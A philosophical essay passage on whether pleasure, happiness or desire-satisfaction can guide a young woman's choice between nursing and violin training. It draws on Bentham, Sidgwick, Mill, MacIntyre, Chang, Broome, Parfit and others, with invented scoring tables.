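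Bentham might answer that the numbers for intensity already allow for this. An hour rates 8 exactly when it is worth two hours rated 4, so there is nothing left to weigh. But if Ana finds the numbers by asking how much walking she would give up for an hour of music, they record her preferences, and the sum seems only to restate them. Rawls makes a similar point about economics. Economists can prove that if a consumer's preferences are consistent in certain ways, some utility function gives the higher number to whichever option she chooses. The function describes the outcome of her deliberation but gives her no method for deliberating.

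He concludes that the hedonist has made no advance on ordinary deliberation. That seems too strong. Ana could work out her rates of exchange in easy cases and apply them to hard ones. Suppose she has often cut a walk short to hear somebody play, and has generally found an hour of music worth about an hour and a half of walking. That rate gives her a reason to go on the hike this Saturday. The reason comes from her preferences, but not from an existing preference between these two outings. This method will help her less with her training, because a nurse and a violinist may settle on different rates.

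A further complication is that how much something hurts may depend on what else a person values. *Subjective utility moderates bidirectional effects of conflicting motivations on pain perception* explains that researchers have proposed a continuum from pleasure to displeasure on which a person can weigh conflicting motives. It describes a model in which pain should diminish if the person values something else in the situation more than relief, and should grow if relief matters more to her. In line with the model, experiments in animals and humans have found that a reward can inhibit pain. The human results also suggest that this effect is larger when the two motives conflict more.

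If so, Ana can't estimate the pleasure of the hike and the pain of the blister separately and then subtract. A blister may hurt less on a ridge she is delighted to have reached than it would in her kitchen. She would have to estimate the afternoon as a whole, which is harder but still meaningful. The research also gives some support to the idea that people and animals weigh pain and reward against each other. But it describes how they do this, so Petrarch could accept every result and still refuse his thousand pleasures.

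### Sidgwick's definition

Sidgwick wanted a definition of pleasure that could be used to measure it, and he tried two simpler ones first. One was that pleasure is the kind of feeling that moves us to keep it, as Spencer and Bain had more or less said. Sidgwick thought this inexact, for reasons Shaver sets out. Exciting pleasures move people more than their intensity as pleasures would justify. Someone being tickled will struggle to make it stop, though the feeling is hardly painful. And a man in a warm bath may feel no impulse to do anything, though he might if someone tried to drain the water.

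Sidgwick then asked whether pleasure is a simple quality of feeling, like sweetness, and found no such quality. All he found in common among pleasures was that people regard them as desirable. He therefore adopted the definition mentioned earlier with Mill's proof, on which pleasures are feelings that appear desirable simply as feelings. The person having the feeling need only apprehend it as desirable "at least implicitly", and the greater of two pleasures is the one she apprehends as preferable. If Ana is proud of her blister because it proves that she is tough, the blister still isn't a pleasure, because she doesn't value it for how it feels.

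Rawls accuses Sidgwick of relying on a view that Sidgwick rejects, that pleasure is a measurable quality of feeling. Sidgwick wants pleasure to be the final criterion for weighing knowledge, beauty and friendship against one another. Rawls thinks that only such a quality could serve this purpose, and that without it the hedonist's method "no longer provides instructions that can be followed". He suspects that Sidgwick avoided admitting such a quality because it would have been so implausible as a supreme aim.

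Two recent philosophers, Roger Crisp and Thomas Hurka, also think that Sidgwick was at heart committed to the view that pleasure is a simple quality. One of their arguments is that he needed pleasures to have definite intensities, and people rarely make definite judgements about how desirable their feelings are. Shaver uses the point about intensities against them, since Sidgwick himself doubted that anyone could establish definite intensities and called the belief in them an assumption that experience can't verify. Ana can't compare two feelings by having them at once, because they might merge or weaken each other. If she has them one after the other, she must rely on memory for at least one, and she can't check that memory against a feeling that has gone.

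A hedonist can use Shaver's reading to answer Rawls. Sidgwick's method does instruct a person to imagine each experience as accurately as possible, set aside its causes and effects, and prefer the one that seems more desirable. Ana, for example, may lean towards the concert mainly because she would like to be able to say that she went. When she considers only how the two outings would feel, she may prefer the hike. Sidgwick's definition also explains why pain counts against pleasure, since pleasure seems desirable and pain undesirable. Chris Heathwood, whom Shaver cites, doubts that a simple-quality view can explain this, because two simple feelings would merely differ, as the tastes of coffee and apples do.

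So Ana can follow Sidgwick's method, but she will have to use judgement where Bentham promised a measurement. This is a serious loss for her choice of training. Sidgwick treats a person as the final authority on her own feeling while she is having it. Ana the nurse would be the authority on how it feels to get a frightened patient to sleep, and Ana the violinist on how it feels to play a difficult passage cleanly, but neither could make the comparison that Ana needs at 18.

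### What enjoyed experiences have in common

Sidgwick's failure to find a common quality led to what philosophers call the heterogeneity problem. Derek Parfit's examples include quenching a great thirst, hearing music, working out a difficult problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. All are pleasures, but they don't seem to share any one feeling. Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, traces much of the confusion about hedonism to the belief in a uniform sensation of pleasure, and says there is no such feeling. *The Hedonic Good*, one of the Gifford Lectures, similarly warns that using one word for such varied things can make them falsely appear unified.

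If these philosophers are right, the numbers in Ana's table measure nothing that the two outings share. But an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pleasure points out that people often say one thing gives them more pleasure than another, even when the experiences are otherwise very different, and they don't seem to mean only that they desire it more strongly. Philosophers have offered four main accounts of what people might mean, which Broi surveys in *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*.

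The simplest account is that there is a distinctive feeling of pleasure. G. E. Moore held this view, and Ben Bramble has defended it more recently. On this view, every pleasant experience contains that feeling, so the concert contains sounds and pleasure, and the hike contains wind, effort and pleasure. This would suit Bentham best, since it would let Ana rank her Saturdays and her trainings by the amount of one thing. It is also the view most vulnerable to the heterogeneity problem, because people who look for the feeling often can't find it.

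That isn't conclusive, because an experience can have a component that we can't pick out. Broi points out that the flavour of a strawberry combines taste and smell, and nobody can separate the two by attending to the flavour. People who are gradually losing their sense of smell tend to complain first that they can't taste their food. Pleasure might be a component of this kind, though the strawberry example gives us no reason to think that it is.

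C. D. Broad, Crisp and Aaron Smuts treat pleasantness as a "hedonic tone" that belongs to the whole experience. In defence of this account, Shelly Kagan compared pleasantness to loudness. A trumpet and a clap of thunder sound nothing alike, but one is louder than the other, and neither contains a separate sound of loudness. Crisp compared it to colour, since red things and blue things are all coloured although they share no shade.

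The analogy matters if Ana wants to use the theory. Loudness comes in degrees, so if pleasantness resembles it, she can ask which Saturday would have more of it. Being coloured doesn't come in degrees in that way, because red is no more coloured than blue. Someone who prefers Crisp's analogy would have to explain separately how one experience can be more pleasant than another.

Feldman's own account makes pleasure depend on the attitude of taking pleasure in something. This easily covers the parent in Parfit's list, who takes pleasure in the fact that her child is happy and need not have any special sensation. Pleasures can still be compared on this account, even though a person can take pleasure in almost anything. Ana can take pleasure in both outings and take more in one of them, just as a diner can find all the dishes salty and one of them saltier. The word "pleasure" also doesn't cover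 everything people aim at. The man who wants his debts paid after his death can enjoy expecting the payment, but he won't be there to take pleasure in it when it happens.

William Alston, Thomas Carson and Heathwood explain pleasure by desire. Roughly, an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants to be having it because of how it feels. Smuts (2011), in *The feels good theory of pleasure*, argues that explaining pleasure by our reaction to an experience gets the order of explanation backwards. Most people would say they want a massage to go on because it is pleasant, and would find it odd to say the reverse.

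Experiments with electrodes in the brain's supposed pleasure centres seem to raise another difficulty for the desire account. Subjects felt compelled to keep stimulating themselves, but they also reported anxiety and alternating sensations of heat and cold. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer conclude that the subjects desired the stimulation without getting pleasure from it. Shaver suggests in reply that the subjects may have wanted to press the button rather than to have the feeling that followed, in which case the account doesn't imply that they were enjoying themselves.

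The desire account counts only desires for an experience one is having, so it doesn't turn "pleasure" into a name for whatever people want. But it brings back part of MacIntyre's difficulty, because how much pleasure an hour contains depends on how strongly Ana wants the experience, and her training will affect that. Suppose a conservatoire teaches her to want a perfect performance so fiercely that the rare success is overwhelming. On this account she gets great pleasure from the success, but partly because she has learned to want it so much. She can still compare the two careers by the pleasure each would bring, if she can compare the strengths of desires she has never had.

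Introspection seems unlikely to settle which account is correct. Some philosophers report that ice cream, being loved and a good detective story all share a positive buzz, while others think these pleasures share no quality and that every theory must explain why. Broi thinks we are poor at observing the structure of our own pleasures. He proposes investigating whether pleasure is a natural kind, a real grouping in nature, which would let philosophers use evidence other than introspection. Ana does not need the answer on Saturday, because on any of these accounts she may enjoy one outing more than the other.

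### Mill's competent judges

According to Mill, earlier utilitarians preferred the pleasures of the mind to those of the body mostly because mental pleasures last longer, are safer and cost less. Bentham's table can include these advantages. Mill thought that a utilitarian could also consistently say that some pleasures are better in kind. The *Lecture Supplement on Mill’s Utilitarianism* quotes his argument that it would be absurd to estimate pleasures by quantity alone when we consider both quality and quantity in estimating everything else. In his view, people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure should judge which is higher.

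This would help with both of Rawls's objections. A person who cares about the quality of her pleasures looks less like a fanatic, and the judges can supply the weights that the feelings don't provide. Ana wouldn't have to work out how many pleasant walks equal one great performance, because she could ask people who have experienced both.

But it is unclear what the judges are reporting. If they prefer the higher pleasure because it is more pleasant, the difference in quality is only a difference in quantity. If they prefer it because it is nobler or brings them closer to the truth, they are using a standard other than pleasure. Sidgwick objected, as Shaver explains it, that Mill had stopped considering pleasures merely as feelings and was also counting the circumstances that go with them. Mill might reply that one feeling can seem more desirable than another even as a feeling, but on Sidgwick's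 definition that would make it the greater pleasure.

MacIntyre doubts that there are any competent judges. In *A Short History of Ethics* he notes that Mill's judge must have experienced both sides, and that only the wise man who agrees with Socrates is supposed to have done so. He asks how Mill could know what it is like to be a satisfied fool, any more than the fool could know what it is like to be Mill.

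The objection is weak against comparisons of single pleasures, because Mill could eat a pie, read some Wordsworth and say which he enjoyed more. It is much stronger against comparisons of lives, because the fool's satisfaction consists partly in not missing things that Mill would miss, and Mill couldn't experience that by living like the fool for a week.

Ana's choice of training is closer to a comparison of lives. She might find a woman who left an orchestra at thirty to become a nurse. But this woman has only ever nursed as a former violinist, and her musical past may affect how she experiences the work. If Mill is right that our capacity for the nobler feelings dies without exercise, she may also have forgotten much of what she used to enjoy about playing. Her testimony is still evidence, and several such people would be better than one, but it is weaker than the judgment of someone who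 knows both lives from within.

### Whether "it is pleasant" is always a reason

Bentham's sum assumes that the pleasantness of a thing always counts in favour of doing it. Anthony Kenny made a similar claim when he wrote that "pleasure is always a reason for action". He added that it isn't always a sufficient reason, since there may be strong reasons to abstain. He meant only that it is always silly to ask a man why he wants pleasure. In his 1965 paper, MacIntyre says that he found Kenny's claim convincing at first and then became less and less sure why.

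MacIntyre's doubts come from the case of the unopened Guinness. He kept writing his paper instead of drinking it, though he didn't particularly enjoy writing papers and was in no great hurry to finish this one. It therefore makes sense to ask why he apparently didn't want pleasure at that moment. MacIntyre says one might then expect it to make sense to ask why a man does want pleasure, a question Kenny had called silly.

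One solution is to say that pleasure can explain why someone does something without making it strange when he doesn't. "It was on my way home" explains why a man went into a shop, but he doesn't have to explain why he passed nine others. On this view Kenny is right that pleasantness always gives a reason, but a person may choose not to act on many such reasons. A strict hedonist, however, has to say that MacIntyre made a mistake by carrying on with his paper if he would have enjoyed the Guinness more, counting everything that followed from it.

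MacIntyre also says that anything can give a person a reason for action, depending on what he wants and on his current projects. That may be true of a man halfway through a paper, but it doesn't help Ana, who is still choosing which projects to have. *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* suggests a more useful role for pleasure. Finding an activity pleasant can give a person a new end, and not merely show her another means to pleasure. Suppose Ana expects to hate a day on a ward but finds that she likes it. She may begin to want to be a nurse for the sake of the nursing itself. The pleasure has helped her to choose, although she hasn't measured it and isn't aiming at it.

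## Whether different kinds of happiness can be compared

Ana's table for her Saturdays put an hour of music and an hour of walking on one scale. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre denied that any such scale exists. He thinks that if a follower of Bentham or Mill tells us to choose whatever will bring us the most pleasure or happiness, we should ask which pleasure or which happiness they mean.

MacIntyre says that the pleasure of drinking Guinness is not the pleasure of swimming at Crane's Beach, and that drinking and swimming are not two means to the same end-state, unlike Ana's two buses, which both go to the nursing school. He thinks whole lives differ in the same way, since a monk's happiness is not the same thing as a soldier's. There are "no scales of quality or quantity" on which to weigh them. So a person can't choose between drinking and swimming by asking which gives more pleasure,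 or between the monastery and the army by asking which gives more happiness. And if happiness can't settle one person's choices, MacIntyre argues, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" has no clear content either.

In 1966 MacIntyre complained that "happiness" had come to mean too little. In *After Virtue* he argues that the word covers too many different things, each of which may be quite definite. On his view, even a full description of a monk's happiness and a soldier's wouldn't tell us which was greater, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a violin case's weight of three kilos is greater than its length of eighty centimetres.

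The new argument therefore applies to hedonists who escape the old one, such as Bentham, who defined pleasure as one type of sensation. MacIntyre now calls that definition false. The new argument also goes further than the heterogeneity problem, which leaves open whether a person can enjoy one thing more than another.

### Meynell's reply

Hugo Meynell, in *MacIntyre on Morality*, grants that happiness isn't one simple thing and that nobody can measure it precisely, yet denies that this makes it useless for choosing. It is often silly to worry about whether a visit to the zoo gave more pleasure than a walk in the country. But raging toothache is plainly worse than a few prods from a dentist, and vaccination, though mildly painful, was plainly more pleasant than smallpox.

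The vaccination example is a weaker reply to MacIntyre than it looks. It compares a little pain with a great deal of pain and illness, whereas MacIntyre was talking about different kinds of happiness. Someone could believe that a monk's joys can't be compared with a soldier's and still choose to be vaccinated.

The example does help with MacIntyre's claim about the general happiness. He admits that nineteenth-century reformers appealed to utility to good effect, in public health and in extending the vote, but says that a fiction used in a good cause is still a fiction. Meynell's examples suggest a simpler explanation. A reformer who wanted better drains had to compare a street full of disease with a healthier one, which is as easy as comparing smallpox with a vaccination and requires no fiction about a precise total of happiness.

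Meynell has a better reply to the example of the monk and the soldier. He agrees that it is pointless to ask which life is happier in general, but he thinks the question has an answer for almost any given person, because some people would be wretched and ineffective as soldiers and others would be just as unsuited to a monastery. A wise counsellor might have excellent reason to discourage even a keen recruit. The same goes for the choice between swimming and drinking stout. Some people enjoy swimming far more, and an alcoholic who has been sober for a year would do much better to swim. Meynell adds that he once very much wanted to be a professional musician, and is now certain that he has been happier and more useful as an academic.

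These examples are easy partly because one option offers so little happiness. The recruit who would be wretched in the army doesn't have to weigh a soldier's happiness against a monk's, since he would get hardly any of the soldier's. MacIntyre's argument is strongest for a person who would flourish in either life. Meynell is sure there aren't many such people, but he offers no evidence. Even if he is right, they may be common among those who want advice, because someone who knows he would hate the army seldom agonises over whether to enlist. Ana hesitates between nursing and the violin because she has good reason to think either would suit her.

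So "useless" is too strong. A person can use happiness to rule out lives that would make her miserable, and this is often what she most needs to know. But Meynell hasn't shown that happiness can guide a choice between two lives in which a person would be happy in different ways.

### Lacking a common unit

MacIntyre argues that because no scale exists for measuring different kinds of happiness, happiness can't be used to choose between objectives. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains why this doesn't follow. Two things are incommensurable if they lack a common unit of measurement, and incomparable if no ranking of them is true. The idea of incommensurability comes from the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, even though the diagonal is longer.

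Chang describes two ways of ranking things without a precise common unit. One is to put them in order, as in a list of priorities. The other is to use a rough measure, an idea she takes from Derek Parfit, who thought we can compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a historian. Ana might be confident that nursing would make her much happier than accountancy without knowing whether it would make her twice as happy.

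Bentham does need a unit for his calculation, and even one like the degrees on a thermometer wouldn't be good enough. As Chang points out, 20°F isn't twice as hot as 10°F, because zero on that scale doesn't mark the absence of heat. If it is true that "there are no scales", Bentham's sum fails. But Ana doesn't have to judge a whole life by adding up measured hours. She can rank two lives without a sum if she can compare them as wholes.

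MacIntyre might reply that the difference in kind prevents even a ranking. Chang answers this sort of argument in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection she edited on the subject, by comparing a trivial instance of one value with an outstanding instance of another. Sparing yourself a small inconvenience and saving a stranger from severe trauma are goods of different kinds, but saving the stranger is clearly better overall. Happiness seems to allow similar comparisons. A monk with forty years of deep peace is happier than a soldier who has one good evening in the mess and is bored for the rest of his career. Their happiness still differs in kind, so a difference in kind can't by itself prevent a comparison.

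Chang also insists that things are comparable or incomparable only in some respect. Two lives might be incomparable in happiness but comparable in accomplishment. The respect matters because it determines what can justify the choice. In one of her examples, the judge of a piano competition can't defend his decision by saying that the winner looked charming or had a better reputation, because the prize was for musical talent. Likewise, if Ana chooses nursing for its steady salary, she may have chosen sensibly, but happiness hasn't guided her choice unless the salary matters because it would make her happier.

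### The small-improvement argument

MacIntyre therefore needs a separate argument that some kinds of happiness are incomparable, and philosophers have developed one that doesn't rely on the lack of a unit. Chang considers it the most powerful argument of its type. Her example, adapted from Joseph Raz, compares a career as a clarinettist with one as a lawyer. Ana's version has three premises and a conclusion:

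1. After careful thought, Ana judges that neither nursing nor the violin would make her happier than the other.
2. The violin with an extra £10 a month would make her slightly happier than the violin without it.
3. The violin with the extra £10 would still not make her happier than nursing.
4. So nursing and the violin, as they were before the extra £10, would not make her equally happy.

To see why the conclusion follows, suppose the two careers would make Ana equally happy, at 70 out of 100 each. If the extra £10 is worth a tenth of a point, the improved violin career scores 70.1. Ana would then be happier as the better-paid violinist than as a nurse, which contradicts the third premise. The starting score doesn't matter, because if neither career scores higher, the scores must be the same, and any improvement should then break the tie.

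The argument rules out "happier", "less happy" and "equally happy". If these are the only possibilities, the two careers are incomparable in happiness.

Donald Regan, another contributor to Chang's collection, objects to the first premise. He thinks that when two things are very different, we aren't entitled to say that neither is better, only that we don't know. His explanation also fits Ana's reaction to the £10. If her estimate for each career could be wrong by ten points, an extra tenth of a point can hardly change her mind, even if one career would in fact make her much happier.

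In reply, Chang imagines a committee comparing two candidates for a philosophy post, Eunice, a metaphysician, and Janice, a moral philosopher. The members read both candidates' work, gather opinions from around the country, discuss everything at length, and conclude that neither is more talented than the other. Chang says that the members have positive evidence for this conclusion, so they aren't confessing ignorance.

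That may be true of the committee, but Ana has no comparable evidence. She is predicting two lives she hasn't lived, so Regan's objection is stronger for careers than for candidates. The small-improvement argument works better for MacIntyre's own example of stout and swimming. A man who has often done both may still say that neither is the greater pleasure, and he may not change his answer if the stout is a little colder. It is harder to believe that he doesn't know which pleasure is greater than that Ana doesn't know which career would make her happier.

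### Parity

Chang accepts the premises of the small-improvement argument but doesn't think they establish incomparability. She imagines a third philosopher, who is almost the same as Eunice but slightly more skilled technically and slightly less clear as a writer. Neither is more talented than the other, and if Eunice improved a little, she still might not be the more talented of the two. The small-improvement argument would then imply that the two are incomparable, which is hard to believe of philosophers so alike.

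Chang concludes that two things can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. She explains parity by asking whether two things differ in value and whether the difference favours one of them. If nursing would make Ana happier, there is a difference and it favours nursing. If the careers would make her equally happy, there is no difference. If they are on a par, there is a difference, perhaps a large one, but it favours neither career.

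A difference that favours neither side sounds odd, so Chang compares it to distance. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, and that distance has no direction. The comparison is limited, because Glasgow is also north of London. Chang admits that in everyday examples like this, the difference without a direction depends on one that has a direction. She suggests that differences in value need not work this way, but says she is offering only a sketch, not a full defence of parity.

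### Vagueness in "happier"

John Broome thinks we don't need a new relation, because ordinary vagueness explains these cases. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), he imagines a choice between an adventurous career and a secure one. He keeps the adventurous career the same and varies the pay of the secure one. If the pay is very high, the secure career is better, and if it is very low, the adventurous career is better. For some salaries in between, there may be no determinate answer. Chang could agree with all of this, but she would say that at those salaries it is definite that neither career is better, while Broome would say it is indefinite which is better, much as it is indefinite whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall.

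Broome thinks much of this vagueness arises because a comparison depends on several things and nothing settles exactly how much each one counts. Suppose that Ana's happiness in a career depends only on the company she has and on how absorbing she finds the work. Suppose also that company could reasonably count for anything between 30% and 60% of the total, with absorption making up the rest. The scores below are invented, and the army is included as a career that Ana would hate.

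| Career | Company | Absorption | Total if company counts for 30% | Total if company counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 8 | 5 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Violin | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Army | 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Broome prefers a theory of vagueness on which a vague statement is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. Each acceptable weighting is one way of making "happier" precise. Nursing would make Ana happier on some weightings and the violin would on others, so neither would definitely make her happier than the other.

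The table also explains the small-improvement argument. If the extra £10 adds 0.1 to both of the violin's totals, they become 6.9 and 5.7, and nursing is still ahead when company counts for 60%. The violin's totals would have to rise by more than 1.2 for it to be ahead on every acceptable weighting. Eunice and her near-twin fit the same pattern, since one is ahead if clarity counts for more and the other if technique does. So Chang's example is a good reason to doubt that such things are incomparable, but it gives no reason to prefer parity to vagueness.

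Broome's argument against a definite middle zone, whether of parity or of incomparability, starts from what he calls the collapsing principle. It says that if it is false that A is better than B, and not false that B is better than A, then B is better than A. He supports it with the example of Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians. Suppose it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, and not false that Exe was greater than Wye. Broome thinks it obvious that the next suburb should be named after Exe, and that this could be obvious only if Exe was in fact greater.

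Suppose there were a range of nursing salaries at which, definitely, neither career would make Ana happier and they wouldn't make her equally happy. We would expect the range to have a blurred upper edge, where the violin definitely wouldn't make her happier than nursing but it was unclear whether nursing would make her happier than the violin. By the collapsing principle, nursing would make her happier at every salary in the blurred region, so there would be no blur. With a single extra pound of salary, nursing would go from definitely not making her happier than the violin to definitely making her happier. Broome can't believe in such a sharp boundary, so he rejects a definite range of this kind.

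Other philosophers have attacked the principle. *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) calls it dubious and finds the argument based on it unconvincing. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers to holiday in large countries but otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland isn't large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland definitely isn't better than France, but it isn't definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but France is better only if it counts as large, and that is unsettled.

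Broome thinks the principle may still be true in common cases, and Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without using it. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) models some comparisons as vague and others as cases where it is definite that neither thing is better. Nobody has shown that this mixed view is impossible, so Broome's explanation is attractive mainly because it assumes less. All sides agree that words like "better" are vague, and vagueness alone can explain why the extra £10 doesn't settle the choice.

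### What to do when neither option is happier

The views differ more in the advice they give. If Regan is right, Ana should try to find out more, perhaps by spending a month on a ward, because one career may well make her happier and she could be about to choose the other. If the careers would make her equally happy, she might as well toss a coin.

If Ana's two options are incomparable in happiness, and happiness is all that matters to her choice, Chang thinks nothing can justify choosing one over the other, so Ana can only pick one arbitrarily. But some philosophers, including Elizabeth Anderson, think norms of rationality can justify a choice even between incomparable things. Ana could also turn to another value, such as usefulness to others, but then she would no longer be choosing by happiness.

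If the careers are on a par, Ana may choose either. According to Broome, Chang's later work says that people facing such hard choices can create new reasons by committing themselves. If Ana commits herself to her future patients, she gives herself a reason to become a nurse. This may be a good way to settle the matter, but the reason comes from her commitment, not from comparing how happy each career would make her. Broome adds that a person may drift into a decision without committing herself to anything.

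To compare what the views imply, Broome adapts a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student in wartime France must choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain and stays with his mother. The next day only a more dangerous passage is available, and he takes it. Neither choice seems wrong by itself, but he ends up with a worse option than one he refused.

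Ana could do the same. Suppose the nursing school offers her a bursary, which would raise both of nursing's totals by 0.5, to 6.4 and 7.3. She turns it down for the violin. The next day she changes her mind, but the bursary has gone to someone else, and she takes up nursing without it. If it is definite that neither career would make her happier than the other, with or without the bursary, then happiness gave her no reason to avoid either choice. On the vagueness view, at least one of her choices was wrong on every acceptable weighting. If company counts for 60%, she should have taken nursing with the bursary on the first day, and if it counts for 30%, she should have stayed with the violin on the second.

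Even so, there may be no fact about which choice was the mistake, and Broome does not think that making the first choice obliges a person to stick to it. His view does explain why it matters that the second offer was worse. Nursing wins on more of the acceptable weightings with the bursary than without it, so Ana had a stronger case for nursing on the day she refused it. It is probably best to settle on a rough weighting before the offers arrive and apply it to each one.

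Some comparisons are still clear even though "happier" is vague. Meynell compares moral questions to the borderlands between England and Scotland before there was a precise border. Some people did not clearly live in either country, but York was clearly in England and Edinburgh in Scotland. In Ana's table, the army ranks below both other careers on every acceptable weighting, so she would definitely be less happy as a soldier.

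The wider the range of acceptable weightings, the fewer clear cases there are. For example, a dull office job with pleasant colleagues scores 6 for company and 2 for absorption, and the violin scores higher than it on every weighting in the table. But if company could reasonably count for as much as 90%, the office job would score 5.6 on that weighting and the violin 4.4, making the case borderline. MacIntyre could argue that the range is so wide for choices between whole ways of life that most comparisons are borderline. He may be right about monks and soldiers in general, where the weighting has to suit everybody. Ana only needs a weighting that suits her, and she can narrow the range if she knows, for instance, that she has been miserable whenever she worked alone, though ten years in either career might change that.

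## Choosing which desires to have

If ten years in a career would change how much company and absorbing work matter to Ana, she might stop asking which career would feel better and instead ask which would give her more of what she wants. Many philosophers and economists take this desire-satisfaction view, on which a person's good consists in getting what that person desires.

A desire counts as "satisfied" here if the desired thing happens, even if the person never finds out and so feels no satisfaction. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gives the example of someone who strongly wants other people not to deceive him. If they deceive him and he never notices, his life feels the same but goes worse for him. Parfit thinks the view should cover only desires about one's own life. Suppose Ana meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, badly wants him to recover, and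 never hears of him again. It is hard to believe that his recovery would make her life go better.

On this view, Ana doesn't need to find a sensation that concerts and hikes have in common. But the view also makes her desires the standard for judging how well her life goes, and her training will change those desires.

### Utility as a record of choices

Economists usually call this standard "utility", a term they took from Bentham and the other utilitarians. By the 1930s, economists had generally recognised that they could explain what people buy without measuring pleasure, if they knew how people ranked the options. "Utility" came to mean any set of numbers that matches the ranking.

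Suppose Ana always chooses tea over coffee and coffee over cocoa. An economist can give tea a utility of 3, coffee 2 and cocoa 1, or use 300, 20 and 1 instead. Both sets of numbers represent the same choices, and neither measures how much she likes tea. If Ana asks why she should order tea, telling her that it has the most utility doesn't help, since that only means that she chooses tea.

This is why Rawls remarked that a utility function records the outcome of deliberation without providing a method for it. In this sense, "Maximize your utility" is a mathematical version of "Try to achieve what you desire". This advice would help Ana even less with her training than with her drinks, because with her training she is partly deciding which preferences the economist will later record.

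The theory does require her preferences to be consistent. If she prefers nursing to the violin and the violin to accountancy, she shouldn't choose accountancy over nursing. But a person could consistently choose whatever made her most miserable. *Rational Fools* (1977), by the economist Amartya Sen, criticises other economists for saying that people always pursue their own interests when all they mean is that people's choices are internally consistent. Sen calls this approach "definitional egoism".

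The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces Sen's best-known complaint, that economists expect one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarize her idea of what should be done, and describe what she actually chooses. Ana could easily need a different ordering for each of the last three purposes. She might believe she would have a better life as a violinist, think she ought to stay home and look after her grandmother, and choose nursing because her parents wore her down. Sen says that a person with no use for such distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

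The history of "utility" fits MacIntyre's account of degeneration better than the history of "pleasure" does. "Utility" once meant one kind of benefit and came to mean whatever people choose. But economists made this change deliberately, and it suited their purpose of explaining demand. The word misleads only if someone concludes that people who maximize utility in the economist's sense must be getting happier in Bentham's sense.

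### Ana's two future selves

The desire-satisfaction view needs desires that can explain why a choice is good, so we will give Ana some. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) describes a case much like hers. A philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Bykvist represents such cases with grids of numbers. In Ana's grid, which is invented, each number shows how strongly she would favour a life, considered as a whole.

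| | Life as a nurse | Life as a violinist |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at 18 | 6 | 7 |
| Ana after training as a nurse | 10 | 4 |
| Ana after training as a violinist | 4 | 10 |

Whichever training she chooses will create the standards by which she later judges the choice, so she will be glad that she chose it and will think the other would have been a mistake.

She could try to satisfy the desires she has now. This rule favours the violin by 7 to 6, though it would favour neither life if she rated both at 7. Its main weakness is that it ignores the other two rows. If ten years of orchestral playing would leave her hating the violin, the rule would still favour it, because at 18 she doesn't hate it yet. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of a man whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he turns ninety, in return for an extra £50 this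 month. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety, and it would be strange to pay the £50 merely because his present self is the one deciding.

Ana could instead try to satisfy the desires she will have. But this rule favours whichever career she is going to choose, nursing or the violin, so she must predict her choice before she can apply it. Bykvist argues that a rational person who already believes she will do something has nothing left to deliberate about, so such a rule "short-circuits" deliberation.

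Some people have the opposite problem. Pettigrew imagines a woman who is considering writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would see that the book falls short of them and wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, which the book would have met, and wish that she had. If she judges each choice by the desires she will have after making it, both are wrong. Ana may be in the same position about the violin, since a conservatoire would teach her to hear faults in her playing that she now misses.

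Parfit shows that the rule can even lead to a contradiction. He can spend an evening at a party or stay at home reading *King Lear*. Suppose a theory holds that he had the better evening if he never regrets his choice. If he stays at home and never regrets it, the theory implies that reading *King Lear* was better than going to the party. But he wouldn't have regretted going to the party either, so the theory also implies that the party would have been better than reading *King Lear*.

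Parfit's remedy is to compare how strong his preferences would be after either choice. If he would be mildly glad that he had gone to the party but very glad that he had read the play, the play gives him the better evening. For Ana, this suggests a rule of maximizing total satisfaction, under which she chooses whichever life would satisfy her desires more, including the desires it would give her. The rule no longer depends on what she will actually do. The numbers in the grid give a tie at 10, but if the violinist would rate her own life at only 8, nursing would score higher.

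This requires the nurse's 10 and the violinist's 10 to be on the same scale, and so far nothing guarantees that they are. As Pettigrew explains, a person's utilities represent her preferences equally well after we multiply them all by the same positive number. We could double the violinist's ratings to 8 for nursing and 20 for the violin without changing her preferences, and her 20 for the violin would then exceed the nurse's 10 for nursing.

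The usual way to fix a scale, as Pettigrew describes it, is to give Ana's best outcome 10 and her worst outcome 0, then use gambles to place everything between them. If Ana the violinist would be indifferent between certainly being a nurse and a gamble with a 40% chance of her best outcome and a 60% chance of her worst, nursing scores 4 for her. Doing this separately for each future self gives each a definite scale, but both will score 10 for their best outcome, however much or little they care about it. If a conservatoire would make Ana passionate and a hospital would make her placid, we couldn't tell from the gambles.

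### An addiction that is always satisfied

Even if we had a common scale, adding up satisfactions could give the wrong result. Parfit imagines that someone offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, though you would begin to suffer if you went without for an hour. This needn't worry you, because you will always have plenty of the drug.

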